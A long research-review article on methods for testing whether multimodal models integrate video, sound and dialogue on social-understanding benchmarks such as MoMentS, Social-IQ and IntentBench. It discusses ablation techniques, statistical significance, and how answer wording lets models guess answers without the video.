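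A fourth method replaces the video or sound with a written caption, which tests whether a model does better when given the same facts in words. However, a caption seldom conveys exactly the same facts. It can supply the inference that the question was meant to test, as when "she looks out of the window" becomes "she looks away in annoyance". The quality of the caption also depends on the person or model that wrote it. Al Nazi and colleagues had to caption the sound for GPT-4o mini, and they warn that its results are not directly comparable with those of models that received the audio.

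Deletion is a good way to test what a user loses by sending only a transcript, since the model would receive the same input in both cases. Swapping is better for testing which input the model follows. If deletion, blanking and swapping all lead to the same conclusion, it is unlikely to be a side effect of any one method.

### The perceptual score and Social-IQ

An early attempt to standardise such tests was the perceptual score, which Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, based on shuffling. To measure how much a trained model relies on video, they give each question the video from a randomly chosen item in the test, leave the other inputs alone, and record how far accuracy falls. They repeat this with several random videos per question and average the results:

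perceptual score = [Acc(all inputs) − Acc(one input shuffled)] / Z

Dividing by Z makes scores comparable. Z can be the model's own accuracy, or the difference between perfect accuracy and the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. Before division, the score is the gain from video given everything else, with video removed by swapping. It therefore has the same limitation as that gain, because when two inputs are redundant, a model may rely on either and both can score low.

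The best-known result concerns Social-IQ, a collection of questions about social situations in YouTube videos. A model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. A model that always gave the more common verdict would score 57.1%. Gat and colleagues tested an attention-based model that predates large multimodal models.

| Input shuffled | Accuracy after shuffling (67.4% before) | Drop | Drop divided by accuracy |
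|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57.1% | 10.3 | 15.24 |
| Question | 65.2% | 2.2 | 3.25 |
| Video | 64.4% | 3.0 | 4.39 |

The figure is 15.24 for the answer, 4.39 for the video and 3.25 for the question. The text of the paper mistakenly gives 3.25 for the video, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion that the model relied mainly on the wording of the proposed answers.

To check this, Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers alone, without videos or questions. It scored 68.7%, above the 64.8% they obtained from the published baseline model with all its inputs. The classifier could do this because the annotators tended to write correct answers that sounded positive ("the boy feels excited") and incorrect ones that sounded negative ("they feel uncomfortable around each other"). An off-the-shelf program that judges whether text sounds positive or negative scored 66.7% with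 no training on the task. This second test was essential because the low score for video could otherwise have meant that the answers and the videos carried the same information. The results show how a test of social understanding can reward something much simpler, but they don't show how a 2026 model would use the same videos.

### The additive-projection test

Hessel and Lee (2020) approached integration more directly in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* They asked how well a model would do if it scored each possible answer by adding a contribution from the text to one from the picture, with neither contribution depending on the other input. Their method, EMAP, computes the closest approximation of this kind to an already trained model.

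The first step is to run the model on every text paired with every picture, including pairs that do not belong together. If f(t, v) is the model's score for an answer given text t and picture v, the approximation for item i is:

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = mean of f(tᵢ, v) over all pictures + mean of f(t, vᵢ) over all texts − mean of f over all pairs

The testers then compare the accuracy of f̂ with the original model's. If f̂ is much less accurate, the effect of one input depended on the other.

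Suppose a model detects sarcasm from words and tone. It gives "sincere" a score of +1 when both are warm or both are cold, and −1 when they clash. Warm words then score +1 with one tone and −1 with the other, which averages to 0. Cold words also average 0, as does each tone. Every term in the formula is therefore 0, so the approximation does no better than chance, while the original model is always right.

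Hessel and Lee confirmed that the method detects interactions where a task demands them. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed so that the question alone is a poor guide to the answer, the score of a model called LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. They then tried seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as classifying the intent or sentiment of social media posts. On six of them, the best model's score barely fell, even where it had beaten simpler models that could not represent interactions. Researchers might have credited its higher scores to integration, but the test showed that they came from something else.

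The method has practical limits for today's benchmarks. It takes 10,000 runs for 100 clips and 250,000 for 500. It also requires every item to have the same possible answers, such as "sincere" and "sarcastic". In ordinary multiple-choice questions, option B is a different answer each time, so averaging its score across questions would be meaningless.

A more basic limit is that some integration is additive. In the office scene, the flat voice and the concert tickets together made it probable that the woman did not mean "great", though neither did so alone. An ideal observer would combine these two pieces of evidence by adding their weights on a logarithmic scale of odds, and the additive approximation would reproduce that reasoning perfectly. A model may therefore combine its inputs even if its accuracy does not fall under EMAP, although a fall is good evidence that it does.

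### How large a difference is large enough?

A model's score would differ somewhat on another sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so two separate tests of 100 questions could easily fail to distinguish a score of 85% from one of 92.5%.

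In an ablation, the model answers the same questions in each condition, so testers can compare the answers question by question. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. For right-or-wrong answers, a common choice is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare two language models on Yiddish. It ignores the questions on which both conditions gave the same result and tests whether the rest split between the conditions more unevenly than chance would explain.

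Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right from the transcript and 78 with the video added. If 10 wrong answers became right and 2 right answers became wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 24 and 16, it would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The gain is eight points in both cases, but only the first is reasonable evidence that the video helps. The second case may still matter, since at least 40 answers changed when the video was added. Some of those changes may be random, which testers can check by running the same condition twice.

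Many benchmarks ask several questions about each clip, and a model's answers to them are not independent. If a model misidentifies the speaker, it may get every question about that scene wrong. Miller recommends standard errors that treat related questions as a cluster, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the usual ones. Kołos and colleagues addressed the same problem by calculating confidence intervals from resampled pictures, keeping each picture's questions together. Many evaluations seem to neglect such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

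Comparing more conditions raises the chance of a false positive. Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and a 5% significance threshold would flag 0.75 of them on average even if none of the differences were real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that handles any number of conditions on the same questions and corrects for multiple comparisons. To keep the comparison paired, testers can calculate the four-term interaction formula for each question and then average the results.

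Guessing also adds noise, which testers can reduce by asking each question several times. Kołos and colleagues rotated the answer options in each multiple-choice question and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right answer in every position. This cut the score expected from random guessing to 0.4%.

Sorting the questions helps more than any of these refinements. On the ten joint questions of the invented test, a model that guesses gets six or more right only about 2% of the time, while the integrator gets all ten. Ten well-chosen questions can therefore give clearer evidence of integration than the average over all hundred.

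### A checklist for a sound ablation

- Use the same model, questions, answer options and instructions in every condition, and include the question-only baseline.
- To test tone of voice, leave the transcript in place and add or remove only the sound.
- Sort the questions by the evidence that people need, with separate groups for each input, before looking at the model's answers.
- Report the results for each type of question as well as the average, and include questions for which the removed input should make no difference.
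- Remove the input in at least two ways, and read a sample of the answers for refusals, nonsense or the same answer every time.
- Check that the scores leave room to rise and fall.
- Repeat each condition with the options in a different order.
- Compare conditions question by question, treat questions about the same clip as a cluster, and give a confidence interval for the difference.
- Claim integration only if the model succeeds with both inputs on questions that it cannot answer from either one.

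## Does video help when the model already has the dialogue?

Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested this on eleven open models from 2024 and 2025, using MoMentS, their set of questions about mental states in short films. Nine models could process video. On short clips, adding video to the transcript raised the scores of all nine, by about six points on average. On long clips, the average gain was about three points, and one model did worse. They concluded that models "still predominantly rely on textual cues". The scores support this better for long clips than for short ones, and also suggest that much of the gain from video had little to do with faces.

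### How the questions were written

The team chose 168 films from a YouTube channel for short films. The films last about 15 minutes on average, and 144 are in English. Language models had shown little knowledge of the channel's films in earlier tests, so they were unlikely to answer from memory. The team used GPT-4o to find films with interesting social dynamics based on their synopses. This method may have favoured stories that are easy to tell in words.

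Sixteen annotators, most of them students of psychology or social science, wrote 2,335 questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They watched the whole film first, and each specialised in two or three of the seven theory-of-mind abilities. One question was why an old man gives a bearded man a beer and then leaves the cabin. The correct answer is that the old man wants the other man to follow him so they can talk outside. Annotators could tag a question as depending on a face or gaze, on body language, or on something in the speech.

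Every question comes with two clips that end at the same moment. The focused window contains only the scene needed to answer the question and lasts 42 seconds on average. The full window starts at the beginning of the film and is about nine times as long.

Plausible wrong answers are hard to write. In an early pilot, four models picked the correct answer 55% to 61% of the time without any part of the film. For the final set, annotators therefore wrote the wrong answers on a platform that checked them immediately. The platform shuffled the four options and had a language model answer the question six times without the film. If the model was right five or six times, the platform flagged the options as too easy to guess. The model was GPT-4o-mini for the first 800 questions and GPT-4o for the rest.

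On the final questions, the same four models scored between 35% and 40% without the film, much lower than in the pilot but still well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The lenient threshold may partly explain why they still beat chance. If a model had an even chance of guessing a question correctly on each try, it would get five or more tries right only about 11% of the time, so most such questions would pass. The four models may also use clues that GPT-4o misses.

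### What video added to the transcript

In the basic comparison, each model answered once from a machine-made transcript and once from the same transcript plus video frames. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Focused, transcript | Focused, with video | Gain | Full, transcript | Full, with video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.6 | 52.0 | +6.4 | 47.0 | 49.4 | +2.3 |
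| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.4 | 51.8 | +6.4 | 46.0 | 46.6 | +0.6 |
| LongVA-7B | 41.5 | 44.5 | +3.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.4 | 44.3 | +5.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 | −3.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | +5.6 | 63.2 | 66.0 | +2.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | +9.3 | 53.3 | 61.1 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 56.2 | +10.4 | 46.8 | 53.4 | +6.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV | 38.4 | 43.1 | +4.7 | 37.6 | 41.0 | +3.3 |
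| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (8B) | 47.1 | 50.2 | +3.1 | 47.8 | not reported | |

A score near 50% on 2,335 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, so gains of five points or more are very unlikely to be due to chance, but InternVL2.5-8B's gain of 0.6 points in the full window could be. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each film has about 14 questions and results on those may be correlated.

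Models scored lower on longer clips only when the clips included video. The eight models tested in all four conditions averaged 46.2% on the focused transcript and 47.0% on the full one. With video, their average fell from 52.6% in the focused window to 50.0% in the full window. Villa-Cueva and colleagues attribute the drop to open models' difficulty with long videos.

Three people watched the full window with sound and answered 100 of the questions. They averaged 86.3%, about 20 points above the best model, and their majority vote was right 91% of the time. The team did not test people with the transcript alone. Perhaps people would also have gained only six points from the picture. If so, most of the gap would come from models understanding the dialogue less well than people do.

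### Did the models gain from faces?

Video helped with all seven abilities. The next table shows the average gain over the transcript in the focused window for the four smaller video models, which cannot process sound, and the three audiovisual models. Some questions test more than one ability, so the counts add up to more than 2,335.

| Ability | Questions | Gain, video models | Gain, audiovisual models |
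|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 1,026 | +5.9 | +6.6 |
| Emotions | 599 | +6.4 | +5.5 |
| Desires | 386 | +4.4 | +5.2 |
| Beliefs | 379 | +4.5 | +6.0 |
| Knowledge | 329 | +6.2 | +6.6 |
| Percepts | 316 | +4.4 | +7.9 |
| Non-literal communication | 222 | +4.8 | +4.1 |

Most differences between abilities are too small to rank the abilities with confidence. Still, it is surprising that the video models gained only 4.4 points on percepts, since what a character can see or hear often depends on where people are standing. Models also scored lowest on percepts and beliefs in both windows.

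The cue tags allow a more direct test of whether models read faces. If they did, video should help far more on questions that depend on a face than on the rest. Questions tagged for face or gaze gained 6.5 points with video, hardly more than the average of about six for all questions. Questions tagged for body language gained 7.9 points, and speech-related ones gained 3.6.

The pattern was no clearer when models heard the dialogue instead of reading it. Adding video then raised the three audiovisual models' scores by 6.8 points on face and gaze questions and 8.1 on body language questions, less than the 8.4 points they gained over the whole test. The lack of a larger gain on face and gaze questions is better evidence that models underuse faces than the modest overall gain is, though it depends on the tags being right. Each tag reflects one annotator's opinion, and nobody checked whether people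 could answer the tagged questions without seeing the face.

Video may have helped in a simpler way, by showing whom the question is about. MoMentS identifies characters by their appearance instead of their names, as in "the man in blue". Transcripts seldom include such details, so a model that has only the dialogue must guess which speaker the question means. A single frame can identify the man without revealing anything about his mental state. Testers could measure this effect by adding a short description of each speaker's appearance to the transcript. Any remaining gain from video would be better evidence that the model uses the characters' behaviour.

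Some of the gain from video on foreign-language films may come from reading subtitles. Most of these 24 films have subtitles on screen, which the team thinks may help models connect the dialogue to the picture. In the focused window, video raised the average score of the six video models by 8.8 points on the foreign-language films and 5.6 points on the English ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the gains were 15.5 and 9.4 points. However, subtitles cannot explain most of the overall gain, because foreign-language films account for only about 15% of the questions and the gain on English films is nearly as large as the overall gain.

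### Do the models rely predominantly on text?

Villa-Cueva and colleagues base this claim on the small gains from video. The natural comparison is with how much the transcript adds to the question alone. To check how well the platform had worked, the team gave four of the models only the questions and answer options, with no clip or transcript. Comparing those scores with the focused-window results shows how much the transcript and the video each added.

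| Model | Question only | With transcript | With transcript and video | Added by transcript | Added by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 | +5.5 | +6.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 | +9.1 | +6.4 |
| LongVA-7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 | +6.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | +2.3 | +5.9 |
| Average | 36.8 | 42.7 | 48.2 | +5.9 | +5.4 |

On average, video added about as much as the transcript had, and it added more for LLaVA-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These figures do not show that the models relied mainly on dialogue when they were given video of a single scene.

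The results differ for the full window, where the same four models gained 7.0 points from the transcript and only 0.7 from the video, so the claim holds up well for long clips. A user would get about the same results from giving one of these models an entire film as from giving it only the script, but the video helps somewhat if the user cuts out the relevant scene.

"Text" can also include the wording of the question and its options. In the focused window, the four models averaged 23.2 points above random guessing when given all the evidence. Of those points, 11.8 came from the questions and options alone and 5.9 from the transcript, so written material accounts for about three quarters of the total. The claim is therefore correct in this broad sense, but mainly because models can guess answers from the wording.

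These calculations depend on the order in which the inputs were added. Because the transcript came first, its contribution includes everything that the dialogue and the picture both reveal. The team did not test silent video, so the interaction between the two inputs cannot be calculated. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the interaction would be positive only if the model scored below 46.5% on silent video.

The larger models might give a different result. LLaVA-Video-72B scored 62.1% with the transcript, but it has no question-only score, so it is unclear how much of that came from the dialogue. Qwen2.5-Omni, which gained more from video than any other model, has no question-only score either.

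### Sound in place of a transcript

An audiovisual model can listen to the dialogue instead of reading it, and should do better by listening if it uses tone well. The team compared sound with transcripts in three models. These are the models' scores in the focused window.

| Model | Transcript | Sound | Transcript and video | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
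| VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV | 38.4 | 34.2 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (8B) | 47.1 | 39.6 | 50.2 | 48.3 |

Without video, only Qwen2.5-Omni did better with sound than with the transcript, and it lost that advantage when video was added. The transcripts were a weak baseline. On 50 films that people had also transcribed, the speech recogniser made about one error for every five words. It also missed speech or assigned it to the wrong speaker 36% of the time someone was talking.

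These results do not prove that the models ignored tone, because the models may also have misheard some of the words, and the team never gave them the transcript and the sound together.

VideoLLaMA2 and MiniCPM-o gained more from video when they heard the dialogue (9.4 and 8.6 points) than when they read it (4.7 and 3.1 points). Both started from a much lower score with sound alone, which left more room for improvement, so the larger gains don't necessarily show that they combine voice and face. The published gains by ability are also hard to reconcile with the overall gain. Five of the seven abilities show average gains above 11 points when video is added to sound, but the three models gained only 8.4 points overall.

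Two speech models, which cannot process video, differed in how much the length of the recording affected their scores. Kimi-Audio-7B scored 48.6% with audio from the focused window, higher than any of the smaller models scored with a transcript, but only 31.7% with audio from the full window. Qwen2-Audio-7B scored 35.5% and 34.5% respectively, about the same as other models scored with no clip.

### Why did video not help more?

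Villa-Cueva and colleagues suggest several technical causes, including the use of 64 evenly spaced frames, which can miss brief cues. But for a focused window of average length, 64 frames works out to about three every two seconds, enough to catch most expressions.

The team also tried 96 frames on 1,500 of the questions, but this did not consistently improve scores. In the focused window, LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 50.7% to 49.7% and InternVL2.5-8B from 51.7% to 50.4%, while LongVA-7B rose from 42.9% to 44.6%. In the full window, InternVL2.5-8B gained 2.6 points and LongVA-7B lost 2.9. In an average full window, 96 frames are still about four seconds apart, so sparse sampling may explain part of the weak result there. The team recommends picking frames that show faces, hands and shifts of gaze, but did not test this.

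Another proposed cause is that models have trouble matching speech to speakers. The transcripts made this harder because their speaker labels were often wrong. Newer omni models still vary in this ability. *SocialOmni* (2026) tested 11 of them and found that different models led at identifying the speaker, judging when to join a conversation and choosing what to say, so a model that replies well may still be weak at working out who said what.

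Weak audio processing, the third proposed cause, could explain why sound did no better than a transcript, but not why adding video to the transcript raised scores by only about six points, because the models received no sound in that comparison.

The visuals may also have repeated much of what the dialogue revealed. We can't rule this out without scores from people who had only the transcript.

### Newer models and longer films

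*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested several commercial models on 325 MoMentS questions. GPT-4o scored 70.7%, OpenAI's o1 67.6%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 64.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63.8%, GPT-5.2 63.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.0%. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Still, GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o.

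We can learn little from these scores about what video contributes, because the researchers did not test the models with any inputs removed. The scores are also hard to compare with the original results. The prompt that Park and colleagues printed includes video frames, the question and the options but does not mention a transcript. If the models had no dialogue, GPT-4o's score would be impressive for silent video, but we would still need a score without the frames to interpret it.

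Park and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models do better when they reason step by step. Villa-Cueva and colleagues had argued that this was unlikely to help until models received better evidence. An ordinary instruction to reason step by step lowered the scores of five of these six models by 0.5 to 3.4 points and raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's by 2.0. Park and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt, with instructions to describe what was visible, interpret the situation, and then choose an answer in light of social norms. It raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score by 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, but changed the other four by less than two points. The two Gemini models, at least, may have been limited by how they used the frames as well as by the quality of the frames.

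In one example, a model used the picture and still answered wrongly. A young man leaves his last therapy session and repeats "I love you" outside. The model's step-by-step reasoning stated that the therapist was indoors and could not hear him, and concluded that he was reassuring himself. The expected answer was that he regretted not saying it earlier and wanted to make sure the therapist heard. The model located both people correctly but inferred the wrong motive, so more or better frames might not have changed its answer.

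*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer test that includes the silent-video condition MoMentS lacks. It has 6,327 questions about what characters in 94 feature films know and believe. Models had to write their own answers, which removes the clues that answer options can give. A language model graded each answer by how many of the required facts it included. The models received subtitles, written captions of the video, both, silent video, or silent video with subtitles. The video conditions used the open models Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4.

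Models answered better with video than with captions or subtitles, which Shaar and colleagues take as a sign that the questions need visual evidence. All the models still left out a lot, and the best included barely half as many of the required facts as a model that had read the screenplay.

This result is more favourable to video than the full-window MoMentS results, even though the films are far longer. The models are newer, but the questions also differ. One is about how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*, and the answer depends on promises and discoveries spread across 83 minutes. A language model wrote the questions from screenplays, which include stage directions as well as dialogue, so an answer can depend on events that no character mentions. The models received one frame every five seconds, which is enough to show who was present and what happened but would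 miss many brief expressions. Video probably helped them more by showing what characters had witnessed than by showing their expressions.

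## How many questions can be answered without watching the video?

Without the film, four models answered 35% to 40% of the MoMentS questions correctly. Other tests of social understanding are easier to answer without the video. On IntentBench, a prominent test for omni models, a model can probably answer a little under 40% of the questions from their wording alone, and a model trained on similar questions can score even higher without video or audio.

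### How wording gives an answer away

Agrawal, Samudio Lezcano and colleagues (2024), in *Listen Then See*, print an item from Social-IQ 2.0, the 2023 successor to Social-IQ. It asks how a man in a gray sweater feels. Slightly shortened, the options are:

- He feels indifferent because he is apologizing.
- He believes his work is correct.
- He feels remorseful because he is apologizing.
- He stands by his actions.

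Only two of these options name a feeling, so a reader can discard the others. Both reveal that the man is apologizing, and people who apologize are more often remorseful than indifferent, so a reader can guess the correct answer, "remorseful," without watching the video. An insincere apology would have made a much better question, because the wording would have suggested the wrong answer and a reader would have needed the man's face or voice to find the right one.

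Options can also differ in tone, length or detail. Gat and colleagues found that correct answers in Social-IQ tended to sound positive. Correct answers may also be longer or include details that nobody would invent, since the writer is describing something real. The prompt for *SIV-Bench* (2025), a test about social relationships, requires the model writing the wrong options to match the correct answer's length, style and grammar. But detail isn't always a reliable clue. One Social-IQ question asks why a blond man seems sad. The correct answer is that another man doesn't want his children raised with religion, and the wrong one is that the two don't get along. Three small models given only the question and options all chose the vaguer, wrong answer.

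Other questions can be answered from general knowledge. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a question about where a person is pouring cooking oil, with the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok as options. Stronger models are better at eliminating implausible options like these. On VideoMME, a general video test with four options per question, GPT-4o scored 47.0% without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. A test that was hard to guess when it came out may therefore become easier to guess with each new model.

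In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks in October with models that included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 35 of them, at least one method that used no frames came within five points of a strong model's score with the video. The share rose from 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 to 34% of those released since. Song and colleagues suspect this is partly because benchmark builders now use language models to write questions and answers.

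### Social-IQ and its repair

Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained T5-small, a small language model, on only the answer options from the original Social-IQ, with no question, transcript or video. It picked the correct option every time. On Social-IQ 2.0, which has almost entirely new questions, it scored 63.4%, against 25% for random guessing.

To find out what T5-small had learned, Guo and colleagues exchanged options between questions and tested it again, still without showing it any question.

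| Change to the options | Social-IQ, two options | Social-IQ, four options | Social-IQ 2.0, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
| Wrong answers replaced with wrong answers to other questions | 97.4% | 100% | 59.7% |
| Correct answer replaced with the correct answer to another question | 97.3% | 100% | 62.4% |
| Wrong answers replaced with correct answers to other questions | 50.2% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
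| Correct answer replaced with a wrong answer to another question | 49.9% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

T5-small did just as well when the "correct" option answered a different question. Its accuracy fell to chance when the options were all correct answers or all wrong ones. It had evidently learned to tell answers that annotators wrote as correct from those they wrote as wrong, which requires no understanding of the people in the video.

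DeSIQ uses these swaps to repair the dataset. Every wrong option is the correct answer to another question, taken from the same video in one version and from a different video in another. *SocialIQA* (2019), a written test of social common sense, had already used a similar method, in which workers created wrong options by correctly answering a different question about the same situation. After the repair, T5-small's score from the options alone fell from 100% to about 34% on Social-IQ with four options, and from 63.4% to 28.1% on Social-IQ 2.0.

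The new version, which Guo and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only when a model sees the options by themselves. When they also gave T5-small the question, in a network that processed question and options together, it scored 57.2% on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0. ChatGPT, with no training on the test, scored 59.6% from the question and options, and 59.2% with the transcript added. The repair removed the clue in the options alone but made it easier to spot options that don't fit the question, because the correct answer to one question is often an odd answer to another. If a question asks why a woman is crying, for example, a model can easily reject an option that explains how two men met.

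Video and sound each helped T5-small. Its score rose from 57.2% to 68.9% with video and to 74.1% with sound, but fell to 52.0% with the transcript and 37.7% with all inputs combined. Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The drop with all inputs suggests that this simple way of combining them worked poorly.

### IntentBench and its easy questions

*HumanOmniV2* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced IntentBench to test how well omni models understand intentions and emotions. It has 2,356 questions from Social-IQ 2.0, plus 133 about emotions and 200 about whether a speaker is lying. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o without the videos to find challenging Social-IQ questions and replace wrong options that were too easy to rule out.

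In August 2026, de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues checked whether this had worked in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*. They gave the Social-IQ questions and options to four small language models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. On 26.1% of the questions, all four models chose the correct answer. If they had guessed at random among four options, all four would have been correct on only 0.4%.

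The figure was 24.4% with the original options restored, and 24.2% on a random set of Social-IQ 2.0 questions that are not in IntentBench. Neither the selection nor the new options had made the questions harder to guess. De Vries and colleagues found that the selection had picked whole videos, so it included easy questions as well as hard ones. The replacement options were correct answers to other questions about the same video, much as in DeSIQ, and often didn't fit the question. GPT-4o was also used both to select the questions and to measure their difficulty, which probably made the benchmark look harder than it was.

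The new options made the test harder for models that had the video. On the 1,264 questions with replaced options, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 74.8%, down from 84.7% with the original options. De Vries and colleagues think the score fell because the replacements are true of the video, even if they don't answer the question. If so, the model was using the video partly just to find a statement that matched it.

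Some questions had no fair answer. In a few, the correct answer was "Yes" and a wrong option was "Yes" followed by a reason. Others had "correct" answers in the original dataset such as "this is a test". To find these questions, de Vries and colleagues ranked the Social-IQ questions by how suspicious they looked, then read down the list until they had seen 300 valid ones in a row. They removed 192 questions. Even valid questions can be ambiguous. When Agrawal and colleagues had four people answer a sample from Social-IQ 2.0, all four agreed on only 47.5% of the answers.

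De Vries and colleagues call their revised benchmark IntentBench-Prime. Its "clean" version leaves out the broken questions, and its "hard" version also leaves out the 616 questions that all four language models answered correctly.

| | IntentBench | Clean | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,689 | 2,497 | 1,899 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video and sound | 64.6 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, question and options only | 55.1 | 57.9 | 46.9 |
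| Granite-4.1-8B, question and options only | 52.1 | 53.7 | 41.5 |
| Gain from video and sound (Qwen) | 9.5 | 9.9 | 16.3 |

Even on the hard version, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 46.9 without the video, well above the 28 or so expected from chance. If the model answered some questions correctly from the wording and guessed at random on the rest, the first group would make up about 26% of the hard questions, since (46.9 − 28)/(100 − 28) is 0.26. The same calculation for the full benchmark, where chance is slightly lower, gives a little under 40%. These estimates are rough because a model can also improve its odds by ruling out one or two options.

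Video can still help a model that scores well without it. Song and colleagues measured 46.7% without video on a theory-of-mind test called SoMi-ToM, almost the same as Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the hard questions. But with 32 frames, a model corrected 27 of its 60 answers and changed only one right answer to a wrong one. Multiple-choice questions also don't have to be this easy to answer without the video. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for recorded daily life, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions without the recordings, no better than chance. A stronger model might find clues that Qwen3-8B missed.

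### Question, caption or video

De Vries and colleagues then tested how much of a video's useful evidence a written description could replace. They had a model called ASID-Captioner describe each clip without access to the question. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered the hard questions in three conditions: with the question and options only, with the caption added, or with the video and sound instead of the caption. They also fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one for each condition, by training them further on questions from Social-IQ 2.0 and the emotion dataset.

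| What the model received | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 46.9 | 62.0 | +15.1 |
| General caption | 62.1 | 68.6 | +6.5 |
| Video and sound | 63.2 | 69.5 | +6.3 |

Information about the scene helped Qwen2.5-Omni, but a caption with a general description helped almost as much as the full video and sound. Before fine-tuning, the caption raised the score by 15.2 points, far more than chance could explain. The full video and sound raised it by only another 1.1 points over the caption, and by 0.9 points after fine-tuning. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so these two smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

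This doesn't show that the model ignored faces and voices. The captioner had watched and listened to the clip, so its description could include an expression, a tone of voice or what someone said. The comparison is between using that evidence directly and reading a description of it. Although the totals were similar, the caption may have helped with some questions and the video with others. If so, a model given both would do better than with either alone. De Vries and colleagues did not test that combination.

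The result may also depend on the model. ASID-Captioner is itself built on Qwen2.5-Omni, so both methods may have missed the same cues. A model with better vision or hearing might gain much more from the original clip. The video input was also limited to 32 frames per clip.

Fine-tuning on the wording alone raised the score to 62.0, close to the original model's 63.2 with video and sound. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, but the scores on the emotion questions suggest that the model also learned which answers tend to be correct. Its score on these rose from 37.7 to 75.8 without video or sound, and adding them raised it only to 86.8. There are just 133 emotion questions, and the scoring gives partial credit, but a model could clearly do well on them by learning which emotions the annotators usually chose.

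Fine-tuning also reduced the measured gain from adding video and sound to the question, from 16.3 points to 7.5. The fine-tuned video model did not necessarily use the clip less, since it may have become possible to answer more questions from their wording alone. Either way, the rise in its score from 63.2 to 69.5 doesn't by itself show whether the model became better at inferring mental states or at answering this test's questions.

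On the questions about lying, every version scored between 60.0 and 63.5, with or without the clip. The model may have had no useful cues to deception, or it may have been unable to use the cues it had.

### Does written reasoning make a model look and listen?

Yang and colleagues tried to stop their model, HumanOmniV2, from answering without considering the video. They trained it, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to summarize the video and audio and reason about them before answering. Another language model rated the summary and whether the reasoning used the evidence logically, and training rewarded good ratings as well as correct answers.

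De Vries and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions and clips, but had it output only the letter of its answer. This simpler method did better on three benchmarks.

| Model | IntentBench-Prime, hard | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 63.2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| HumanOmniV2, written reasoning | 66.9 | 47.1 | 58.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 70.4 | 48.8 | 65.2 |

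The directly fine-tuned model scores 70.4 here, not 69.5, because it had more training data than in the caption experiment. HumanOmniV2 took 8.3 seconds per question, versus 1.2 for direct answers, and used an estimated 11 times as much computing for training. AffectOmni, a later model that also writes out its reasoning, matched direct fine-tuning on WorldSense but did worse on Daily-Omni.

WorldSense and Daily-Omni test general understanding of sight and sound. Their questions come from different sources than the training data, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorizing the style of Social-IQ answers. They could still come from better guessing, because de Vries and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model on these benchmarks without the clips.

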